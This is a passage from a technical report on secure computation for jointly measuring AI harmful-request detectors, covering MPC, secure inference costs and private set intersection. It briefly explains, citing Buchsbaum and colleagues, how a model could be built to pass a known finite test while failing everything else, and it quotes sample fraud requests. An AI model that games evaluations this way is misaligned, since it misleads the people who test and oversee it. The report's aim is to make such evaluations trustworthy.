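| Half or more | 3 to 5 | Inputs stay private and any result is correct, but the cheats can stop the protocol, even after seeing the result themselves |

The limit of one half comes from multiplication in Shamir's scheme. To protect a secret from t colluding parties, its owner needs a polynomial of degree t. Multiplying two such secrets gives a polynomial of degree 2t, which takes 2t + 1 points to determine. There must therefore be at least 2t + 1 parties, so fewer than half of them can be colluding. Protocols that tolerate a dishonest majority need other techniques and rely on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve.

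The parties that hold the shares need not be the ones that supply the data. In many systems, the data owners send shares to a few servers run by different organisations and rely on most of these servers not colluding. This assumption has no mathematical guarantee, and if enough servers secretly pooled their shares, the data owners might never find out.

Lindell and Pinkas think the semi-honest model suits hospitals that trust each other but cannot legally share patient records. AI developers are competitors, and each has some reason to want a flattering figure or to see a rival's numbers. A third model, covert security, may describe them better. In this model, parties cheat only if they can get away with it, and honest parties detect an attempt with at least some agreed probability. Lindell and Pinkas recommend it for businesses that cannot risk the embarrassment of being caught. A party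 that cheats undetected could still learn private data or change the result.

### Why a protocol cannot check that an input is true

Even the strongest of these protocols would accept a false count. If firm A enters 10 missed requests instead of 40 and follows every rule, the total falls to 70 and joint recall rises to 93%. As Yao pointed out, no protocol can stop a participant from behaving as if it had a different number. A protocol can at best prevent every other way of cheating.

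This is because the protocol copies the ideal world, where a trusted outsider who receives the number 10 cannot know that the number in the log is 40. Lindell and Pinkas's definition of security therefore allows a party to substitute its input, just as it allows a party to refuse to take part or, when there is no honest majority, to stop early.

The parties can still test under MPC whether a count is negative or larger than the number of harmful requests. They can also require a digital signature on each input and verify it without revealing the input. This works well when someone independent produced the data, such as a bank that signs a customer's statement. But a developer writes its own abuse log and usually decides which requests in it were harmful, so its signature would show that it stands by the number, not that the number is right.

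### When every participant can run the detector

If the detector is open-weight, each developer can run it on its own logs, and a secure sum of their counts is enough to compute joint recall, precision and false-positive rate. *PrivDNN* (2026), which presents a method for running neural networks on private data, notes that sending a model to the data holder exposes the model, but this is not a drawback when the weights are already public.

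A joint AUC requires more than one set of counts. Baykara, Ünal and Akgün (2024) calculate it in *FHAUC* using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. They designed the method for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. The participants already have the finished model and want to know how well it works on their combined test data.

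The participants first agree on a list of thresholds. Each runs the model on its own data and counts the true and false positives at every threshold. It encrypts sums and differences of these counts and sends them to a central server, called the aggregator. The aggregator adds up the encrypted numbers from all participants and combines them with the formula

AUC ≈ Σ (TPₙ + TPₙ₋₁)(FPₙ − FPₙ₋₁) / (2 × P × N)

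TPₙ and FPₙ are the joint counts of true and false positives at the n-th threshold, with thresholds ordered from strictest to loosest. P is the total number of positive (here, harmful) examples, and N is the total number of negative ones.

For example, suppose there are 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. As the threshold falls, the true positives rise from 0 to 60, 90 and 100, while the false positives rise from 0 to 10, 40 and 100. The sum is 60 × 10 + 150 × 30 + 190 × 60 = 16,500. Dividing by 20,000 gives an AUC of 0.825. This result is approximate because the counts do not show how the detector ranks requests whose scores fall between the same two thresholds. Using more thresholds makes the result more accurate.

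Division is difficult under homomorphic encryption, so the aggregator leaves it to the participants. But if they saw the numerator and denominator separately, they would learn more than the AUC. The aggregator therefore picks two random numbers, c and d, and returns these two values in encrypted form, together with c/d:

- numerator × d + denominator × c
- denominator × d

Each participant decrypts the two values, divides one by the other and subtracts c/d, which leaves exactly numerator / denominator.

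On a single processor core, the aggregator took 0.68 seconds to compute the AUC for 100 participants. The result was 99.93% accurate compared with the AUC calculated without encryption. The time did not depend on the number of test records, because the participants sent only counts. An earlier MPC method calculated the exact AUC by privately merging everyone's sorted scores, and took about 1,400 seconds for 8,000 records from eight participants.

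Baykara and colleagues also tested a rival method that adds random noise to each participant's counts to achieve differential privacy. With 15 participants and 458,407 test records, its average AUC was 0.744 even at a strict privacy setting, close to the true value of 0.745. With only 100 records, the noise overwhelmed the data and the average was 113, although an AUC can never exceed 1. The encrypted method was accurate in both cases, but the nearly exact AUC it produces lacks the privacy protection that noise provides.

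The method requires considerable trust between the participants. They all hold the same decryption key, so a participant who colluded with the aggregator could read everyone else's counts. Baykara and colleagues assume that no one colludes in this way and that the participants are semi-honest. A second version of their protocol, which takes almost twice as long, guards against a malicious aggregator by disguising the inputs, running the calculation twice and comparing the answers. It does not protect against a participant who enters false counts.

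### When the weights are secret

With a closed detector and private logs, a secure sum is not enough, and the parties need secure inference.

Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018), in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, proposed MPC for a similar problem. They started from the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker designed diesel engines to behave differently during emissions tests. They show that a seller can game any finite test in this way if the seller knows it in advance. For every finite set of test questions drawn from an infinite range, there is a model that answers all of them correctly and every other question wrongly.

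A tester could keep its test secret by running the model itself, but an AI company may not want to hand over its model, because the tester could copy it or design a test to make it fail. Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that the two sides use MPC to compute Eval(T, M), the score of model M on test T. Both sides learn only the score, so the company does not see the test and the tester does not see the model.

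Hiding the logs from the detector's owner would protect them and make the figure more trustworthy, because the owner could not tune the detector to logs it had never seen. The tester could still choose unusually hard or easy questions. Buchsbaum and colleagues leave the problem of ensuring a truthful test to further study.

Repeated tests create another problem, because a company that submits many versions of its model can learn about the questions from the scores. Buchsbaum and colleagues propose adding noise to each score and announcing only whether the model passed. They prove that the number of models that can safely take the same test then grows almost with the square of the number of questions. But developers would learn much less about the detector's actual recall from a pass or fail than from a score.

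To see whether MPC was fast enough, Buchsbaum and colleagues ran a model that predicts the return on a loan from 48 facts about the customer. They used three servers and a protocol that is secure against malicious behaviour if at most one server is corrupt. The calculation took 15.4 seconds, and each server exchanged about 125 megabytes with the others. The experiment did not include the noise or a full accuracy test, but the researchers expected that the noise would not noticeably affect the speed.

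They also report that the time grows in proportion to the size of the model and the data. This is discouraging for harmful-request detectors, because the loan model had only 32 small decision trees with 16 end points each, while a detector such as the larger Qwen3Guard has billions of parameters and would have to score thousands of requests. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a group that included Google researchers tested a Gemini model on secret prompts and used secure enclaves to protect both the prompts and the weights.

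## What does it cost to run the detector under encryption?

The loan model that Buchsbaum and colleagues ran under MPC in 2018 consisted of 32 small decision trees. Researchers can now run language models with billions of parameters under MPC, but slowly. A model that normally processes a short text in about 0.05 seconds can take 12 seconds under MPC, while the parties' computers exchange tens of gigabytes of data. Developers would face these delays and data transfers only if the detector's weights must stay secret.

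### Cheap and expensive steps

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by large tables of weights, called matrices, and applies non-linear functions between the multiplications.

Without encryption, the matrix products take most of the time. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that under encryption the non-linear functions take most of the time instead, and the matrix products take relatively little.

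To see why, suppose two parties hold shares of a number from the request, x = 12, and of a weight, w = 5. They have also received shares of two random numbers, a = 8 and b = 3, and of their product, c = 24. Neither party knows a, b or c. The parties reveal x − a = 4 and w − b = 2, which gives nothing away because a and b are random. They then use the identity

xw = c + (x − a)b + (w − b)a + (x − a)(w − b)

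In this example, the sum is 24 + 12 + 16 + 8 = 60. Each party can work out its share of the answer without sending any more messages. Cryptographers call a, b and c a Beaver triple, after Donald Beaver, who introduced the method in 1991.

The method also works on whole matrices. Suppose a request has 100 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, and the parties want to multiply it by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. This takes about 1.7 billion multiplications, but the parties reveal only one masked number for each entry in the two matrices, or about 17 million in total. They can do this in one round of messages.

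Comparisons are harder. Suppose the parties calculate modulo 1,000 and use the numbers from 500 to 999 for negative values, so that 990 means −10. A party whose share is 700 cannot tell whether the secret is positive. The secret is 10 if the other share is 310, and −10 if it is 290. To find the sign, the parties have to work out how the digits of both shares add up, including any carrying, without revealing the shares.

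Transformers need a great many comparisons. One common function, softmax, turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Softmax converts attention scores into weights that determine how much each token influences the others. Software usually subtracts the largest score from all the scores first, to keep the exponentials from becoming too large. Under MPC, finding the largest score takes a series of comparisons, followed by exponentials and a division to compute the weights. The GELU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. MPC systems often split its curve into segments and use a simple formula for each, but they need comparisons to find the right segment.

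Even matrix products require some non-linear work, because MPC systems calculate with whole numbers. A system might store 1.5 as 150 and 2.5 as 250. The product is 37,500, and the system must drop two digits to get 375, which stands for 3.75. Dropping digits from a secret-shared number is a non-linear step.

### Keys prepared in advance

Many systems do part of the work before they receive a request. This preprocessing produces random material, such as Beaver triples, that does not depend on the request. The parties use it up in the online phase, after the request arrives.

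Sigma, a 2024 system that runs language models on graphics processors (GPUs), also prepares its comparisons in advance. It uses function secret sharing, which splits a function into two keys instead of splitting a number into shares. Each party applies its key to the same public number and gets a share of the function's value there. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, describe how this works for values inside a model. To find out whether a secret number x is negative:

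1. A dealer picks a random mask, say 640, and splits it between the parties. It also gives them keys for a function that subtracts 640 from its input and checks whether the result is negative.
2. The parties add their shares of the mask to their shares of x and reveal the total. If x is 10, they both see 650.
3. Each party applies its key to 650 and obtains a share of the answer. This step requires no communication.

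The dealer never sees the request, but it knows all the masks, so a party that colluded with it could recover the secret numbers. The parties also need a new mask for every value. If they used 640 again and saw 655, they would know that the second secret was 5 larger than the first.

Ma and colleagues found that Sigma needs 146 GB of keys to run LLaMA-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on one 64-token text. Keys for 1,000 such texts would take up 146 terabytes (TB), unless the parties generated them in batches and deleted each batch after use.

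### The cost for a 7-billion-parameter model

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) measured these costs in *TRUCE* for a task similar to joint measurement. Their platform tests a model on a private dataset. Its MPC option, which runs on Sigma, hides the data from the model's owner and the weights from the data's owner. They gave each side a cloud machine with an H100 GPU and connected the machines at 24 gigabits per second.

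They also timed each model in the clear, with no protection from the machine's operator, and in a secure enclave on the same kind of GPU. In both cases they averaged the times for ten inputs, using 100-token texts for the language models.

| Model | In the clear | In an enclave | Under MPC | Slowdown under MPC | MPC traffic per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (English text) | 0.00137 s | 0.00161 s | 1.322 s | 965 times | 0.8 GB |
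| Airavata (Hindi text) | 0.00832 s | 0.00845 s | 12.157 s | 1,461 times | 15.1 GB |
| Llama2-7B (English text) | 0.05298 s | 0.05354 s | 12.269 s | 232 times | 38.6 GB |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.00055 s | 0.00058 s | 0.329 s | 598 times | 0.3 GB |

Llama2-7B and Airavata both took about 12 seconds under MPC. Llama2-7B had a much smaller relative slowdown because it was six times slower than Airavata without MPC.

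At these speeds, testing all 5,153 texts in the Llama2-7B dataset takes about 4.5 minutes without encryption and 17.6 hours under MPC. The two machines exchange about 199 TB of data. Rajore and colleagues call the overhead of MPC "tractable", which seems fair for an occasional test with a few thousand short texts.

The 12-second time depends on a very fast connection, however. Even if the traffic divides evenly between the two directions, sending 38.6 GB at 24 gigabits per second takes over 6 seconds, at least half of the total. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the data for the whole test would take more than nine days.

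The enclave added 1% to the running time for Llama2-7B and 18% for BERT-base. The owners send it the model and the data once, and it needs no further communication during the test.

MPC has two other limitations. Both sides must know the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, so only its weights stay secret. Rajore and colleagues also assume that both sides are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn private information from the messages they receive.

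### Faster systems and their conditions

FuseFSS replaces Sigma's separate methods for each non-linear function with one general method. For every value, the parties use one set of keys to make all the necessary comparisons and another to look up the right formula. Ma and colleagues ran both systems on the same two GPUs:

| Model and text length | Sigma, online time | FuseFSS, online time | Sigma, keys | FuseFSS, keys |
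|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | 1.61 s | 1.15 s | 18.1 GB | 13.7 GB |
| BERT-large, 128 tokens | 4.03 s | 3.00 s | 48.8 GB | 37.1 GB |
| LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | 10.92 s | 8.93 s | 146.1 GB | 134.2 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | 12.48 s | 10.62 s | 175.4 GB | 160.0 GB |

FuseFSS cut the time by 29% for BERT-base but by only 15% for the 8-billion-parameter model. It speeds up the non-linear steps but not the matrix products, so the gain depends on the non-linear steps' share of the total time. In BERT-base, the steps that FuseFSS improves took up 56% of Sigma's time.

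These times are for two GPUs in a laboratory. Ma and colleagues estimate that BERT-base would take 3.4 seconds over a fast local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower link with a 4-millisecond round-trip time. Developers with data centres in different cities would be closer to the second case.

FuseFSS also treats the weights as public by default and hides only the input. This suits a customer who wants to use a large model on someone else's servers without revealing the prompt. The method can work with secret weights, but a closed detector may take longer to run than the published times.

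*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) hides the model's weights from the party that supplies the text. It needs only two parties, a client and a server. The client encrypts its text, and the server uses homomorphic encryption to compute the matrix products on the encrypted numbers. The two parties then convert the results into secret shares and use MPC for softmax, GELU and other non-linear functions.

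On a 1-gigabit-per-second local network, EncFormer takes 2.1 minutes to run BERT-base on 128 tokens and 5.3 minutes to run BERT-large. A slow long-distance connection raises the time for BERT-base to 8.9 minutes. Zhu and colleagues calculated these times by adding estimated network delays to measured computing times. BERT-base takes about 4.5 milliseconds without encryption, so EncFormer is roughly 30,000 times slower even on the local network.

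EncFormer also changes the model. Zhu and colleagues replaced the exact non-linear functions with approximations that take less computation, then trained the model further to adapt it to them. On a test of sentiment in film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% for the standard model to 91.8%. On a small test of logical inference, it fell from 72.6% to 70.0%.

Losses like these matter in a joint measurement, which is meant to find out how accurate the detector is, even if they may not matter to someone who just wants a useful answer. If the encrypted version differs from the one developers use, the measurement describes a slightly different detector. At a strict threshold, a small change in scores might noticeably alter the false-positive rate. FuseFSS changes the model less. In 13 comparisons with ordinary inference, its accuracy was never more than 0.6 percentage points higher or 0.25 points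 lower.

### Protection against malicious parties

Das and colleagues examined 62 systems, of which 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four protect against malicious ones. The non-linear steps are again the main difficulty, because they need additional checks for tampering.

*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-party system that remains secure against malicious behaviour. Its comparisons and table lookups use a form of function secret sharing with keys that the parties can verify. On a standard transformer block, it was up to 5.3 times faster than earlier maliciously secure protocols and used up to 4.3 times less communication. On complete BERT and GPT-2 models, its online phase was at least as fast as those of several semi-honest systems. The extra security may therefore add less overhead than it once did, although these models are much smaller than Llama2-7B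 and online speed excludes preprocessing.

Communication for the non-linear steps also grows with the number of parties. In earlier maliciously secure systems, it grows with the square of that number, so going from two parties to six multiplies it by nine. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to linear growth, so the same change only triples it. Its system ran up to 18.9 times faster than existing frameworks and cut communication by a factor of up to 103.

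### Why published results are hard to compare

The speeds reported for these systems are not directly comparable. For example, FuseFSS runs BERT-base about 110 times faster than EncFormer on a text of the same length, but it relies on a dealer, leaves preprocessing out of its online time and treats the weights as public by default. EncFormer needs no dealer and keeps the weights secret. The two systems also use different GPUs and networks.

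Even results for the same system vary widely. Zhu and colleagues list a time of 15.5 minutes for BOLT, an older system, to run BERT-base on a local network. When Ma and colleagues ran BOLT on a BERT model with texts of the same length, it took between five and six minutes.

Das and colleagues studied this problem in 62 systems published between 2022 and 2026. For each of the 1,891 possible pairs, they checked whether both systems were tested with similar models and under the same conditions, including the information kept secret, the parties trusted, the costs counted and the network used. Only 395 pairs used similar models, and only one pair met all the criteria. In that pair, one team had rebuilt the other's system to compare it with its own.

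This standard is strict, since a pair also fails if either paper omits a necessary detail. But missing details explain only 55 of the 394 failures among pairs with similar models. In the other 339, the papers' conditions clearly conflicted.

Das and colleagues found that improvements in cryptography contributed to the reported gains in 49 papers, but were never the only reason, because the researchers had also changed something else, such as the model, the hardware or the way they counted overhead. To get a reliable estimate, a developer would therefore have to test its own detector on its own network.

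### A secret model and several private test sets

Most of this research involves one model owner and one data owner. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2023) studies a problem closer to a joint measurement. Several organisations, such as hospitals, train a model together and want to know how much each contributed. To find out, they test many versions of the model, each trained with a different combination of participants, on everyone's private test data.

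SecSV encrypts the models with homomorphic encryption and splits the test data between two servers. For each layer, the servers multiply the encrypted weights by their shares of the data and combine the results. One of the participants decrypts the combined result, applies the non-linear function to it and splits the answer between the servers for the next layer. At the end, the servers compare the predictions with the true labels, which are also split between them, and count how many are right.

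This avoids the computationally demanding non-linear steps under encryption, but participants see some of the model's intermediate results. Anyone who knew both a layer's inputs and its outputs could work out its weights, so different participants must handle successive layers. Zheng and colleagues say four participants are enough to prevent the simpler attacks. To rule out attacks that span several layers, the system needs at least two more participants than the model has layers. BERT-base has 12 transformer layers, each with several matrix products, so this would take well over a dozen organisations. Zheng and colleagues suggest garbled circuits as an alternative that works with any number of participants.

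SecSV assumes that everyone is semi-honest and that the servers do not collude. One server also learns which test items the model got right, which is more than a joint accuracy figure would reveal.

Zheng and colleagues tested only small models. With a network that recognises handwritten digits, the full calculation took 10.9 hours, or 67 minutes when they ran parts of it in parallel. That was about 40 times slower than without protection. An alternative that encrypted both the models and the data took 76 hours. When SecSV tests a combination of two models, it can save more time by skipping any test item that both models classified correctly. That shortcut would not help developers with a single finished detector.

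### From test models to detectors

Some detectors are within the size range that researchers have tested. The largest Qwen3Guard has 8 billion parameters, about the same as the larger LLaMA model in the FuseFSS experiments. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models are bigger, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the largest in Das and colleagues' survey with full, conventional protection has 13 billion. Sigma reached that size in 2024, and that is still the record. Later systems have run larger models only by making the task easier. One ran a model with 16.4 billion parameters that uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token, and another ran a 70-billion-parameter model with only part of the computation encrypted.

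These detectors have open weights, but their sizes suggest how large a closed one might be. Das and colleagues estimate that running a 70-billion-parameter model once with Sigma's method would need about 115 seconds and 1.4 TB of keys. Sending the keys over a local network at 9.4 gigabits per second would take another 20 minutes.

Running time also depends on how many tokens the detector has to generate. Granite Guardian's score depends only on the first token of its answer, so the model has to run only once per request. A detector that writes out its reasoning has to run again for every token. PUMA, a three-party system in the survey, took 164 seconds for each additional token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 tokens of reasoning would take more than four and a half hours.

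Longer requests also take more time and communication, and the detector must process its instructions and the definition of harm along with each request. With FuseFSS, increasing the text from 32 to 512 tokens raised the time for BERT-base from 0.55 to 5.3 seconds and the communication from 0.18 to 6.3 GB. Communication grew faster than the text because softmax works on pairs of tokens, and doubling the tokens quadruples the pairs.

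The number of requests may be the biggest problem. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample needs about 100,000 requests to include 100 harmful ones. The table shows how long a sample of that size would take to process at the speeds Rajore and colleagues measured.

| | BERT-base | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the clear | 2.3 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Time in an enclave | 2.7 minutes | 1.5 hours |
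| Time under MPC | 1.5 days | 14.2 days |
| Communication under MPC | 79 TB | 3,862 TB |

Using more machines would shorten the time but would not reduce the communication. Measuring recall takes less time and communication if reviewers have already labeled the harmful requests, because the detector only has to run on those. For 1,000 labeled requests, running Llama2-7B would take 3.4 hours and 39 TB of communication.

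## What can private set intersection do with prompts and accounts held by several firms?

Private set intersection (PSI) finds the entries that two or more private lists have in common. This is simpler than running a language model under MPC, which takes seconds and gigabytes of data per request, and PSI can compare two lists of 100,000 entries for less than a tenth of a cent. Firms could use it to learn whether the same accounts appear in several abuse logs. It is much less useful for prompts, because standard PSI matches only identical entries and people who misuse AI models can reword their requests.

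### Why hashing the lists is not enough

A hash function turns any piece of data into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same input always gives the same hash, so two firms could hash their users' phone numbers, exchange the hashes and look for matches. Neither firm could calculate a phone number directly from its hash.

But anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. There are only 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can try them all. The FTC's *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) warns that email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) and Social Security numbers can be recovered from their hashes in the same way. Ed Felten, a former chief technologist at the agency, wrote in 2012 that reversing a hashed Social Security number took less time than getting a cup of coffee, and the FTC says it now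 takes seconds.

The FTC filed a complaint against the online counselling service BetterHelp after it sent Facebook hashed email addresses of its users and visitors. According to the complaint, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would undo the hashing, and Facebook learned who was seeking counselling and used the information to target advertisements.

The firms could mix a secret key into every hash to stop outsiders from testing guesses. But both firms would need the key to get matching hashes, so each could still test guesses against the other's list.

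### A PSI protocol step by step

PSI prevents this by giving each firm a key the other does not know. One standard protocol uses the mathematics of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a 1970s method for agreeing on a secret over a public channel. *On Deploying Secure Computing*, by Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, describes the version Google uses.

Suppose firm A has banned Ana, Ben and Cal, and firm B has banned Ben, Cal and Dee. The firms calculate modulo 107, which means they keep only the remainder after dividing by 107. They use the same hash function, which turns Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee into 14, 62, 75 and 40, respectively. Firm A chooses 3 as its secret exponent, and firm B chooses 5.

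1. Firm A hashes its three names, raises each hash to the power 3 and sends the results to firm B in random order: 39, 81, 69.
2. Firm B raises these numbers to the power 5, shuffles them and sends them back: 11, 44, 87.
3. Firm B hashes its own names, raises each hash to the power 5 and sends the results in random order: 37, 9, 19.
4. Firm A raises these numbers to the power 3, which gives 42, 87 and 11. Two of them, 87 and 11, are also on the list from step 2, so the firms have two accounts in common.

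| Account | Hash | With A's exponent | With B's exponent | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (only at A) | 14 | 69 | – | 44 |
| Ben (at both) | 62 | 39 | 9 | 87 |
| Cal (at both) | 75 | 81 | 19 | 11 |
| Dee (only at B) | 40 | – | 37 | 42 |

The protocol works because the order of the exponents does not matter. If h is the hash of a name, then

(h³)⁵ = (h⁵)³ = h¹⁵

Firm A can guess that Dee is on firm B's list and work out that her hash is 40. But to check the guess, it needs firm B's exponent to turn 40 into 37. With numbers this small, firm A could try every exponent. Ion and colleagues use 256-bit numbers on an elliptic curve and assume that nobody can tell the masked values from random ones.

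Many newer PSI protocols use an oblivious pseudorandom function, in which only one party has a key. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2026) describes a common version. A participant hashes its item and raises the hash to a random power, which hides the item from the key holder, then sends the result to the key holder. The key holder raises it to the power of its secret key and sends it back. The participant then removes its random power, which leaves the hash masked by the key alone, without learning the key.

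PSI can also compare a single item with a very long list. According to Google's *Helping organizations do more without collecting more data* (2019), its Password Checkup tool used PSI to compare a user's login details with more than 4 billion compromised ones without showing the user's details to Google.

### The items, their number or a sum

In the example, firm A learns that two accounts match but not which ones, because firm B shuffled the list in step 2. If firm B had kept the original order, firm A could have traced 87 and 11 back to Ben and Cal.

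Another variant adds up numbers attached to the matching items. Suppose firm B has flagged 5 requests from Ben, 8 from Cal and 2 from Dee. It encrypts each number with homomorphic encryption and sends it with that person's value in step 3. Firm A cannot read the numbers, but it can add the two that came with the matching values. It re-randomises the encrypted total so that firm B cannot tell which numbers were added, and sends it back. Firm B decrypts the total and gets 13.

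| Output | Difference in the protocol | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The items | Firm B keeps firm A's order in step 2 | Firm A learns that Ben and Cal are on both lists |
| Their number | Firm B shuffles the list | The firms learn that there are 2 matches |
| A sum over the matches | Firm B also sends encrypted numbers | The firms learn that there are 2 matches, and firm B learns that the sum is 13 |

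Google released software for the last variant in 2019 under the name Private Join and Compute. It had developed the method to measure how many people bought something after seeing an advertisement, and how much they spent.

Ion and colleagues describe several extensions. Firm A can stop the protocol before computing the sum if there are too few matches. It can also sort its items into groups and have firm B shuffle only within each group. This produces a separate count and sum for every group with roughly the same resources as a single run.

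One run with 100,000 entries on each side took about 74 seconds of computing on a single processor core and 8.1 MB of communication. Ion and colleagues put the total cost at 0.084 cents, three-quarters of it for communication. Running Llama2-7B under MPC on one short text takes nearly 5,000 times as much communication as that run.

The low cost depends on the firms identifying people in the same way and following the protocol. A phone number with a country code and the same number without one have different hashes, so they would not match. Google's *Private Join and Compute* documentation warns that a participant that departs from the protocol could find out which identifiers match. *Two-Sided Malicious Security for Private Intersection-Sum with Cardinality* (Miao and Patel, 2020) presents a version that is secure against malicious parties. Even if every firm follows the protocol, the results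 may reveal too much, a risk that *Learning from Functionality Outputs* (Falzon and Tang) examines in detail.

### Measuring a model with Private Join and Compute

xD, a team at the US Census Bureau, has used the Private Join and Compute protocol to measure a model's accuracy. The team wanted to help government agencies find out whether their models work equally well for different demographic groups. *Measuring Demographic Disparities with Groupwise Private Set Intersection* (Lazovich, 2024) explains that an agency might not record its clients' race or ethnicity, and that agencies that do often cannot share the information for legal, policy or ethical reasons.

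xD's *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025) describes the method. The agency that owns the model tests it on people whose correct results it already knows. It writes a 1 next to a person's identifier if the model was right and a 0 if it was wrong. The Census Bureau supplies a list of people in one demographic group. Private Join and Compute then gives the number of people on both lists, N, and the sum of their ones and zeros, K. The model's accuracy for that group is

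accuracy = K / N

Lazovich, Walton and colleagues (2024), in *Official Statistics for Responsible AI*, give an example of measuring a model's accuracy on the people two lists share. One party has the identifiers 1, 2 and 3, and the other has 2, 3 and 901. The model was right about person 2 and wrong about persons 3 and 901. Persons 2 and 3 are on both lists, so the model's accuracy on them is 50%. To compare groups, the parties run the protocol once for each group.

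The team ran one side of the computation on a government cloud service and the other on a laptop, using public data and an open-source library called Private-ID. The team called the project "only a first step", and xD's *Privacy-preserving model auditing demo* (2025) says it aimed to show what was possible, not to build the best system. In a separate presentation, Walton lists exact results as the method's advantage, and computing requirements and privacy attacks as its drawbacks.

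This resembles a joint measurement in that two organisations obtain an accuracy figure without showing each other their records. The measure would also suit a detector, because accuracy within a group that contains only harmful requests is the same as recall, while overall accuracy is not very informative when harmful requests are rare.

The Census Bureau and the other agency must match their records before they can count anything, because they have different information about the same people. AI developers, however, have the same kind of information about mostly different requests, so they can combine their counts with a secure sum without matching records.

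The demonstration is closer to a case where one organisation has the detector's decisions and another has the true labels for the same requests. This could happen under Anthropic's new arrangement for business customers, where a customer's own employees may review the alerts. Anthropic has not said it plans to measure a detector this way.

### Addresses seen by several networks

The protocols described so far compare two lists. With more participants, it can be useful to find items that appear on several lists but not necessarily all. Arpaci and colleagues developed a protocol that does this to detect attacks on computer networks.

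The data came from CANARIE, which connects more than 700 Canadian research and educational institutions to the internet and collects network logs from 106 of them for a security programme. CANARIE treats an outside IP address as malicious if it contacts at least a certain number of institutions within a set time. In earlier research, this rule caught 95% of attacks that affected several institutions. At present the institutions send CANARIE their logs unencrypted, so it sees far more than it needs.

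The new protocol reveals only the addresses that reach the threshold. It uses Shamir's secret sharing in an unusual way, because the secret is always 0 and everyone knows it. With a threshold of three, an institution works out two coefficients, c₁ and c₂, from each address and a secret key that all the institutions share. The coefficients define the curve

f(x) = c₁x + c₂x²

Institution 1 sends f(1) to a central server called the aggregator, institution 2 sends f(2), and so on. Suppose c₁ = 5 and c₂ = 2 for a particular address. If the first three institutions have all seen it, they send 7, 18 and 33. The aggregator combines the three shares to find the curve's value at x = 0:

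3 × 7 − 3 × 18 + 33 = 0

The result is 0, so the shares belong to the same address. If the third institution had sent a share of 40 for a different address, the result would have been 7. The real protocol uses much larger numbers, so unrelated shares almost never give 0.

The aggregator does not know which shares belong together, and trying every combination would take far too long. If three institutions each hold 144,045 addresses, there are about 3 quadrillion combinations. Arpaci and colleagues therefore use a keyed hash to assign each address to a numbered slot in a table, and the aggregator combines only shares from the same slot. Sometimes two addresses are assigned to the same slot and one is left out, so each institution fills 20 tables with different assignments. This reduces the chance of missing a match to less than about one in a trillion.

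The researchers tested the protocol on logs from 54 institutions for 1–8 November 2023. They ran it on one hour of data at a time, with a threshold of three:

| | Average hour | Slowest hour |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions taking part | 33 | 40 |
| Addresses in the largest list | 144,045 | 220,011 |
| Aggregator's running time | 170 seconds | 438 seconds |

The best earlier method would have needed several days to process the average hour of data. Arpaci and colleagues ran the tests on a single server with 80 processor cores, not in live use across separate networks. The times also exclude the time the institutions need to create the shares.

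Each institution learns which of its own addresses reached the threshold. The aggregator learns which institutions have an address in common, but not the address itself. This protection fails if an institution gives the aggregator the shared key, because the aggregator could then test guesses at the address. A second version divides the key among several key holders and stays secure unless all of them collude with the aggregator, but creating the shares takes about ten times as long. Both versions assume semi-honest parties.

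Abuse logs also contain IP addresses and account identifiers. Fewer firms would mean less computation, because the aggregator has to check 5,456 groups of three when 33 institutions take part but only 20 when six do.

However, the results would be harder to interpret, because many people legitimately use three AI services, whereas an outside computer rarely has a good reason to contact private machines at three universities. Finding an account in several logs would therefore mean little unless the logs listed only accounts that the firms had already judged abusive. Matches could help show how often the logs contain the same users, which matters for the statistics of a joint figure, but they would not show whether the detector had been right about any request.

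### Reworded prompts

A person who wants help with fraud might ask one model to "write a fake bank alert that gets people to enter their passwords" and another to "draft a message from a bank that tricks customers into giving their login details". The requests mean nearly the same thing, but their hashes are completely different, so standard PSI would find no match.

Exact matching can still find prompts that people copy word for word, such as a jailbreak from an online forum. In *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023) similarly use PSI to recognise known harmful files and links, but note that finding new ones often requires classifiers, near-duplicate matching or human review.

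Fuzzy PSI relaxes the requirement for an exact match. It represents each entry as a point and reports a match if two points are close enough:

dist(q, w) ≤ δ

Here q and w are entries from the two lists, and δ is the largest distance that still counts as a match. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) says that large values of δ can make earlier protocols too slow for practical use.

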